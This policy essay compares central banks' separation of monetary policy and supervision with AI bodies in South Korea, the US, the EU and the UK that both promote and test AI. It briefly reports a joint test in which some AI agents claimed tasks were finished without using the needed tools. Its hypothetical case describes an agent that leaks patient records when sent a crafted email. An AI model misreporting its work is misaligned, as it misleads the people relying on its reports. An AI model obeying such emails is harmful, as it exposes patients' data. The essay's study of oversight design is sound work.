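Combining monetary policy and supervision could have drawbacks other than inflation. Goodhart and Schoenmaker (1995), in *Should the Functions of Monetary Policy and Banking Supervision Be Separated?*, surveyed 104 bank failures. According to Ioannidou's summary, which lists 24 economies, there were fewer failures on average where central banks took part in supervision. How often authorities rescued, sold, administered or closed a failing bank did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. Where central banks supervised, rescues used less government money and more money from other commercial banks.

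Fewer bank failures could mean better supervision or a greater willingness to rescue banks that should have closed. The comparison also used simple averages from very different countries, including Switzerland and Venezuela. Goodhart and Schoenmaker concluded that the case for giving supervision to a government agency was getting stronger, because governments were increasingly using taxpayers' money for rescues. But they thought complete separation would be difficult, since usually only the central bank could provide cash immediately.

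The paper by Ampudia and colleagues, published by the ECB, covers more countries and focuses on crises. It compares how often a banking crisis followed a credit boom, a period of unusually rapid growth in lending. The table shows their figures for years after a boom and the rates their counts imply for other years.

| Share of country-years with a crisis in that year or the next two | Central bank supervises | Separate supervisor |
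|---|---|---|
| After a credit boom | 14% (24 of 173) | 23% (26 of 112) |
| Without a recent boom | 14% (73 of 520) | 20% (62 of 305) |

Countries with separate supervisors had more crises even when there had been no boom, which suggests that they differed in other ways that may explain why the top row appears to favour central banks. The counts also overlap, because one crisis can appear in several country-years.

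Governments' reactions to crises could produce part of this gap. Masciandaro and Quintyn observe that countries reopen the debate about supervision after every financial crisis. Britain, Ireland and Iceland strengthened their central banks' role after 2008. When a country has a crisis under a separate supervisor and then moves supervision to the central bank, the crisis counts against separation and the quieter years that usually follow count in favour of combination, even if the move achieved nothing.

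Ampudia and colleagues offer another explanation for the gap. Central banks with supervisory duties capped the size of mortgages relative to house values in 25% of boom years, compared with 9% for separate supervisors. These caps may have made crises less likely, but Ampudia and colleagues could not establish this.

They also found no sign that combining the functions reduced economic growth or pushed inflation further from its target. Their estimates for inflation varied widely with the method, from almost no benefit to a benefit of more than five percentage points, and they advise caution. The ECB combines the functions itself, so it had an interest in a favourable answer. The paper does report contrary evidence, including a 2017 study in which Rutkowski and Schnabel found that moving supervision into the central bank might raise inflation without much benefit to financial stability.

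The evidence on emergency lending favours closer links between lender and supervisor. Drechsler and colleagues, whose 2016 study the ECB paper summarises, examined the years when the ECB lent to banks that national authorities supervised. Weak banks borrowed more from the ECB than strong ones and pledged riskier collateral. The researchers argued that national supervisors had too little reason to be strict because the ECB bore the risk. But lending and supervision were also split between European and national authorities, so the study cannot isolate the effect of separating the two functions.

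### Recent work with euro area data

The ECB has now supervised banks through a pandemic and a sharp rise in interest rates. *Tracking Pillar 2 Adjustments Through Macroeconomic Factors* (2025) examines the extra capital that the ECB required of individual banks between 2021 and 2025. It condenses many national economic indicators into three common patterns and estimates how capital requirements responded to each. The requirements responded faster to changes in particular industries, and in trade and finance, than to the general state of the economy.

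This does not show whether monetary policy influenced the supervisors. The indicators include inflation and market interest rates, but the study does not separate the ECB's rate decisions from the economic conditions behind them. Responding to those conditions is part of a supervisor's job, for example by asking banks for more capital because builders are struggling to repay their loans.

*Doubling up*, published by SUERF, a European forum for research on money and finance, summarises a 2025 study by Behn and colleagues. They use records of individual loans and supervisory data on about 2,000 euro area banks to examine how higher capital buffers and higher interest rates together affected lending and risk-taking. The study does not address whether the officials behind one policy influenced the other.

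Ioannidou's design could be adapted to the euro area. National authorities directly supervise the smaller banks, and only some of those authorities are central banks. If the central banks became more lenient when the ECB raised rates and the other authorities did not, that would be evidence that the central banks' role in monetary policy influences their supervision.

An even better study would compare the same banks under different supervisors. Agarwal and colleagues did this in 2014 for a related question, using American banks that state and federal supervisors take turns examining. Federal supervisors were twice as likely as state supervisors to downgrade a bank. Because the rotation did not depend on the banks' condition, the difference must have come from the supervisors.

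### Why the studies cannot measure internal walls

Most comparisons between countries record only whether the central bank supervises. They therefore put the ECB, with its detailed separation rules, in the same category as the Federal Reserve, with its single board, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, with ministers on its board. Lima and colleagues found some countries hard to classify even as combined or separate. Schoenmaker, in *Institutional Separation between Supervisory and Monetary Agencies*, concluded that the differences between arrangements were "greater in appearance than in reality". Ampudia and colleagues acknowledge that their indicator does not capture overlapping board members or "intra-institutional firewalls".

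A study that records only who supervises banks can fail to show that internal walls work. Suppose ten central banks supervise banks, and five of them have strong internal walls. Inflation is one percentage point too high in the five countries without such walls and normal in the other five. The average excess is half a point, which a study of noisy data could easily miss. The average would be the same if walls were useless and inflation were half a point too high in all ten countries, so the study could not distinguish between the two cases.

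The best recent evidence therefore suggests that combining monetary policy and bank supervision does not reliably raise inflation, but it does not explain why. Internal separation may work, or serious conflicts between the two functions may be rare. Gabriel and colleagues suggest a third reason, which is that every central bank worries about weak banks, whether or not it supervises them.

To isolate the effect of internal separation, researchers would need a case in which a central bank changed how it separated its functions but kept the functions themselves the same. The Bank of England did this in 2017, when its supervisory subsidiary became a committee, but many of the same people stayed in charge and most decisions about individual banks are confidential. The ECB provided another case in 2025, when it temporarily relaxed its limits on sharing information. Researchers could compare supervisory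 decisions before, during and after that period if the ECB published the dates of that period and enough detail about the decisions.

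## Internal separation for bodies that promote and oversee AI

Economists do not yet know how well internal separation works, but several governments already run bodies that need it. As of December 2026, South Korea's science ministry pays companies to build AI models and can order companies that break its AI rules to correct or suspend their conduct. The US Commerce Department tests AI models, restricts their export and helps American companies sell them abroad. Neither body separates promotion from oversight as strictly as central banks separate their own functions.

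### South Korea's science ministry

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) is responsible for the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act's purpose clause lists protecting human rights and dignity, improving the quality of life and strengthening national competitiveness, without ranking them (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, 2025). The amended Act has 17 articles on developing the technology and the industry and ten on ethics and trustworthiness (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026).

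Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, traces this combination to how the ministry got the law passed. The ministry wanted a law quickly, so it combined regulation with support for the industry in one bill, which gave both companies and activist groups a reason to back it. Officials implied informally that promotion was the main aim and that they had included regulation to win over activists and progressive lawmakers. Park, a law professor in Seoul who had advised the ministry against copying the EU's approach, also thinks the ministry wanted authority over a technology that other agencies were competing to regulate. The ministry helped pay for Park's research, which suggests it tolerates criticism but also means that some of the experts best placed to judge it depend on it for money.

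The Ministry of Science and ICT can issue orders under the Act and impose fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but it uses these powers lightly. It has put fines on hold for at least a year, and Digital Today reports that it will investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation. The ministry promised in its press release *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* that officials would spend the grace period helping companies comply.

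Promotion has moved faster. On 18 August 2026 the second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, announced that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage would get six months' use of computing chips worth about 120 billion won ($80 million). The three had got through a contest that gave up to 40 points for benchmark results, 35 for experts' opinions and 25 for users' opinions, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. Safety was not a separate item, although the experts may have considered it. The ministry checked for conflicts of interest among the members of the public who tried the models, even though their scores turned out not to affect the result. The ministry itself had a larger conflict, because the second vice minister's office is also in charge of AI regulation.

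박 (2026) reports in *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다* that in October the ministry raised its aim from capable Korean models to ones that beat the best open models from China. Since July, public bodies have also had to give priority consideration to AI products and services, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

#### The testing institute

South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which tests models, opened in November 2024 inside a research institute that belongs to the ministry. It tested 42 models between January 2025 and April 2026 but published little more than their names and the types of test, according to 이 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. In June 2026 it released what were in effect its first detailed results, from a joint test with Singapore of whether AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, leak confidential data. The two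 institutes found that agents could make serious mistakes with sensitive data even while following legitimate instructions, and that some reported tasks as finished although they had not used the necessary tools. The report did not name the models.

The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said it would publish as much as possible unless the company concerned refused. People in the industry suspected that the earlier secrecy was political, because full results would have exposed the gap between Korean models, including those in the ministry's own programme, and the leading foreign ones. No public evidence confirms this, and testers who need companies' cooperation have other reasons to be discreet.

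The institute is also very small. It had six technical evaluators in September 2026, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026). *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports that the ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027, and less than 30 billion won on safety and trust. Moving 0.5% of the performance and infrastructure budget to safety and trust would more than double the safety and trust budget.

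Members of the National Assembly's science committee made both sets of figures public, so the ministry faces some outside scrutiny. But the committee also handles broadcasting, one of the most contested subjects in Korean politics. Park counts 11 former journalists among its 20 members and only three people with a background in science or technology. The National Human Rights Commission, which can only advise, has also had some influence. In 2023 it recommended deleting a clause that would have allowed AI products first and regulated them later, and lawmakers eventually removed it.

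### The US Commerce Department

The Commerce Department divides the work among bureaus. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models with their developers' agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls. The International Trade Administration helps American companies sell abroad and has run a programme to export American AI since 2025.

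These jobs can conflict. In June 2026 the department imposed an export control on Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and later lifted it. Nam (2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, a leader of the South Korean president's AI strategy council, cited the episode as a reason for the country to keep building its own AI. A control that one bureau imposes for security can therefore cause the companies another bureau serves to lose customers. The trade bureau also comments on other countries' safety rules. The International Trade Administration (2025) advised exporters that South Korea's AI law could be both an opportunity and a regulatory challenge.

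| Feature | South Korea's science ministry | US Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | One Act with both aims, unranked | A mission for each bureau, with no ranking between them |
| Final decision-maker | The minister, for both | The secretary, for both |
| Staff and reporting lines | Separate testing institute; one vice minister's office for AI policy | Separate bureaus, each with its own head |
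| Information | No article in the Act | No known wall between the bureaus |
| Budget | Safety money is part of the ministry's budget | Congress funds the bureaus separately |
| Settlement of disputes | No article in the Act | Formal procedure for export licences only |
| Outside accountability | National Assembly | Congress |

The American arrangement has more separation, mainly because each bureau has its own head and its own money from Congress. When other departments disagree with Commerce about an export licence, they can take the dispute through a series of committees and ultimately to the president. No similar procedure is known for disagreements between the testing centre and the trade promoters, and the secretary would have to settle them.

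### The EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which funds European AI development and has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2026. The office has separate units for enforcement and promotion. Outside scientists can warn it about dangerous models, and courts can review the penalties. But the Commission controls the budget and makes the final decisions on both enforcement and promotion, and no special procedure settles disputes between the units.

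The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the AI industry. The institute has its own staff and publishes many of its findings, so it has two of the seven features at least in part, but one minister controls the budget and is responsible for both promotion and oversight. The institute cannot legally require a company to submit a model for testing or to repair one.

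### A flaw found two weeks before a grant

None of the writers discussed above on South Korea's law proposes internal separation like a central bank's as a remedy. Park's recommendations are about the rules themselves, for example that they should distinguish a company that develops a model from one that uses it. The comparison with central banks is therefore an inference from their record, and the simplest way to test it is with a hypothetical case.

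On 1 March 2027, a science ministry's testing unit finds that an AI agent will reveal patients' records to anyone who sends it a suitably worded email. The developer plans to release the agent to hospitals in April but would need two months to fix the flaw. On 15 March, the minister is due to announce a large grant to the same developer. In this hypothetical case, the law lets the ministry forbid the release until the developer has fixed the flaw.

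If the ministry has no internal separation, the head of testing reports to the vice minister who arranged the grant. The vice minister can let the announcement go ahead without suppressing the finding outright. She can ask for a second round of tests, let the developer fix the problem quietly, or decide that the finding is too sensitive to circulate, and each of these choices is defensible.

#### Under the ECB's rules

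A safety board would draft the decision to forbid the release. The ministry's leaders, who also approve grants, could block it only by objecting before a deadline. If the board's members received the draft on 1 March and took the usual five working days, they would approve it on 8 March. The leaders would then have ten working days to object, until 22 March, which is a week after the announcement. The developer's right to comment would add more time.

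The board could avoid this delay by treating the case as an emergency, giving the leaders no more than 48 hours and hearing the developer afterwards. A leader who wanted the release to go ahead would then have to give reasons in writing, which is harder than asking for another test.

The ECB's information rules would work badly here. Supervisors need special permission to send their assessments to the other side, so the officials preparing the grant might never hear of the flaw. The minister would hear of it, because the leaders sit on both sides. He could appear with the developer's chief executive on 15 March knowing about the flaw when the officials who wrote his speech did not.

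The leaders would also set the testing unit's budget after consulting its head. The public would probably learn how many decisions the board made that year, but not that this was one of them.

#### Under a committee like the PRC

A committee inside the ministry, with a majority of outside members, would make the final decision. It could meet within days, and the minister could not overrule it by issuing an order in the ministry's name. But a minister who chaired the committee, as the Governor of the Bank of England chairs the Prudential Regulation Committee, would hear the evidence, could speak first, and would have the casting vote in a tie.

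British law excludes the head of the Financial Conduct Authority from the Prudential Regulation Committee's discussions of individual firms. A legislature could apply the same rule to anyone responsible for a pending grant, including the minister. The outside members would then decide the case with officials who had nothing to gain from announcing the grant.

The committee would adopt the unit's budget, subject to the ministry's approval. The PRC's money comes from a levy on the firms it supervises, but a levy makes less sense where the ministry subsidises the companies that pay it, since some of the subsidy would come back as levy payments. The committee would report annually on its own independence and would not have to publish its minutes.

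#### Under a subsidiary

The testing unit would be a company that the ministry owned, with its own board. The board would forbid the release in the company's name, and a developer that objected would sue the company. Ministry officials would learn of the finding only if the company told them or if someone held posts at both, as the Governor did when the PRA was a subsidiary. The ministry, as owner, would approve the company's budget. The minister would need a formal power to instruct the board to change its decision openly, and using that power would leave a record.

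South Korea's institute already looks a little like this, because the research institute that houses it is a separate legal entity. It is legally further from its ministry than the PRC is from the rest of the Bank of England, but it has much less authority, because the minister, not the institute, has the power to issue orders.

| | ECB's rules | Committee like the PRC | Subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|
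| Who decides | Safety board, unless the leaders object | Committee with an outside majority | The company's board |
| Who learns of the finding | The leaders; grant officials only with permission | The minister, if he chairs the committee | The ministry, if the company or a shared director passes it on |
| Who controls the unit's budget | The leaders, after consulting the unit's head | The committee, with the ministry's approval | The company, with the ministry's approval |
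| What becomes public | Yearly totals and a general account of separation | Yearly report on independence | Annual report and accounts |

#### The decision that none of them covers

The committee protects the decision on the flaw best, because it decides quickly and the ministry's leaders cannot veto it. But under all three designs, the minister could still announce the grant on 15 March, because central banks' rules were meant to protect supervisory decisions from monetary policy, not to stop a promoter from publicly praising a company whose product has just failed a test.

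A ministry would need a further rule, such as a duty to ask the testing unit in writing, before awarding money, whether any serious finding about the recipient remains unresolved. The unit would answer yes or no, and the ministry would have to publish the exchange later. The minister could still award the grant, for instance because it would pay to fix the problem, but would have to defend that choice.

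Information should also flow differently than it does at the ECB. Testers' findings should reach the officials who award grants, because those officials need to know about serious flaws. News of grants should not reach the testers, who do not need to know that an announcement is two weeks away and may test more honestly if they do not.

Outsiders could check far more of the record in AI oversight than they can at the ECB or the PRA, unless companies could veto publication, as they can in South Korea. A supervisor who reveals that a bank is weak may start a run, so the bank's file can stay secret for years. A flaw in a model is dangerous to publish only until the developer has repaired it. Security researchers often give software companies 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, and a ministry could set a similar limit. Some findings would have to stay secret for longer, such as a way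 to get many models to help make a weapon.

### Whether the model fits a ministry

#### One minister on both sides

At the ECB and the Bank of England, monetary policy and bank supervision are both independent of government. In a ministry that both promotes and oversees AI, a single minister can promote, move or replace the staff on either side, so separating the staff does not restrain the minister.

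Lawmakers can, however, protect part of a ministry from its own minister, for example by giving the members of a committee inside it the same safeguards against dismissal as the PRC's outside members. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch belongs to the transport ministry but publishes its findings on crashes, including recommendations to the aviation regulator. This suggests that a legal duty to publish can provide much of the benefit of institutional independence.

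This reply is weaker in the United States. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress may be unable to stop the President from dismissing members of such a committee. A separate AI agency would have the same problem. Singapore's record suggests that a body close to politicians can punish firms severely, but not that it would do so when the punishment would clearly harm the national economy. That case matters most for a ministry with a few favoured AI developers.

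#### Price stability is not an industry's interest

A central bank's monetary side has no reason to want banks to prosper for their own sake. The ECB, for example, stopped paying interest on banks' compulsory deposits in 2023. A department that promotes AI, by contrast, succeeds when AI companies do, so it will want lenient testing far more often than a rate-setter wants lenient supervision. The South Korean ministry has told the public that the country's developers will overtake their Chinese rivals, so any finding that delayed a release would also delay the ministry's goal.

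This is the most serious objection, because it limits what the central banks' record can prove. If Goodhart was right that monetary policy and supervision seldom conflict, the ECB's internal separation may have lasted partly because it was seldom tested. Separation inside an AI ministry would face steady pressure from one side. The US Atomic Energy Commission and the Monetary Authority of Singapore are closer precedents, since both combined promotion with oversight, but their records are mixed.

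A ministry that promotes AI has a reason to have safety flaws fixed, as promoters may point out, because hospitals will not buy an agent that leaks patients' records. But this gives the ministry no reason to disclose the flaws, and the suspicion about the Korean institute's unpublished results shows how concern for reputation can favour secrecy.

Separation can still be useful despite this objection, but an AI ministry needs stronger separation between its functions than a central bank does. A law could rank safety above growth, as Singapore's does. It could also prevent the promoters from controlling the testers' budget and choice of research from the start, which the Atomic Energy Commission failed to do.

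#### Too few experts to divide

Few people can test advanced models, and AI companies pay them well. A ministry with six evaluators can hardly split them into two teams. The Korean institute ran 42 tests in 16 months, or about one model every 12 days. People to write the rules have also been scarce. Asia Business Daily's *Government Promoting AI, Only One Person in Charge of AI Law* reported in April 2025 that a single official was drafting the details of the AI Basic Act. The ministry then had 45 people working on AI policy, while the EU was assigning 140 to its own law.

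The Atomic Energy Commission's advisers used the same argument against creating a separate agency in 1961. The dispute over emergency cooling partly supported their argument, because the regulators soon learned what the Commission's own researchers had found. But the Commission could have shared expertise without giving its promoters control of the research budget.

A ministry could likewise let both sides share computers and technical staff while keeping their decisions separate. The most serious conflict would arise if an expert helped choose a developer for a grant and then tested its model, because a bad result would reflect on the expert's choice. The ministry could bar anyone who had scored a developer's application from testing that developer's models for two years. Even with six evaluators, it could follow this rule if other people judged the grant applications.

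Scarcity also makes the Korean institute dependent on AI companies, and internal separation within a ministry would not remove that dependence. In 2026 the institute agreed to share methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities with OpenAI, and it works on testing with Google DeepMind and Anthropic under agreements that the ministry signed. It can learn a great deal from these companies, but it will also have to test their models.

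#### Testers without legal powers

Bank supervisors can demand a bank's records, make it hold more capital and, in many countries, close it. Most AI testers can only ask companies to cooperate. The British institute and the American testing centre depend on companies' consent, and the Korean institute lets companies refuse publication. The ECB's non-objection procedure would be of little use to a unit whose decisions are not binding.

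Legal powers over AI companies exist, but bodies other than the testers often hold them. South Korea's minister can order a company to suspend its conduct, the European Commission can fine it, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security can stop it from exporting a model. A legislature could require the official who holds the power to respond to a serious finding in writing and within a deadline. The testers still would not decide what action to take, but there would be a record if a minister ignored their findings.

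Until testers have such powers, their main influence comes from publishing their findings. An AI ministry's internal separation should therefore mainly protect their right to publish without the approval of the minister or the developer, whereas a central bank's separation mainly protects the supervisor's decisions. Companies might then refuse to cooperate, and the government could respond by limiting grants and public contracts to developers that accept testing and publication.

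This answer also supports keeping promotion and oversight together. The largest fine under South Korea's Act is 30 million won, while each developer that won support in August 2026 received computing power worth about 40 billion won, more than 1,300 times as much. Threatening to withhold the next round of support would influence a developer far more than the fine. A ministry that promotes AI can therefore use its support to make AI safer, but only if someone other than the promoters can decide when to withhold it.

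### The case for a separate agency

A separate agency would not have to persuade the promoters' own minister to act against them. It could ask the legislature openly for money, and it would be more credible when it declared a model safe. The case for a separate agency is strongest where the overseer can block a release, because a single decision could then make a favoured developer lose its lead and force the minister to break a public promise.

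A new agency would also have disadvantages. It would need its own lawyers, computers and evaluators, and would have to recruit from the same small group of experts. It would lose the influence that comes with awarding grants unless the law made grants conditional on its approval. Its work might also overlap with that of other regulators. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* already identifies a challenge in aligning the science ministry's rules with those of the country's separate data protection regulator. In a fast-moving incident, separate bodies may lose days negotiating, as Britain's three authorities did over Northern Rock.

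Making a regulator a separate agency does not guarantee that it stays free of promotional aims either. Congress, for example, had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rewrite its mission statement. A government determined to favour an industry can write that aim into any regulator's mandate.

A country should therefore choose between internal separation and a separate agency based on how many testers it has and what powers they have. Six evaluators who can only give advice would make a weak agency, and would gain more from a protected budget and a right to publish. A unit the size of Britain's would be large enough to stand alone, and would have more reason to do so if Parliament gave it power to block a release.

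A country can also start with internal separation and create a separate agency later, but those in charge have little reason to make the move, and the Atomic Energy Commission's leaders put it off for years. Lawmakers could instead write a trigger for the move into the statute, for example by requiring a vote on a separate agency as soon as the testers gain the power to stop a release. South Korea could do this through amendments to its AI Basic Act, which a working group began drafting in September 2026, according to 이 (2026), *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*.
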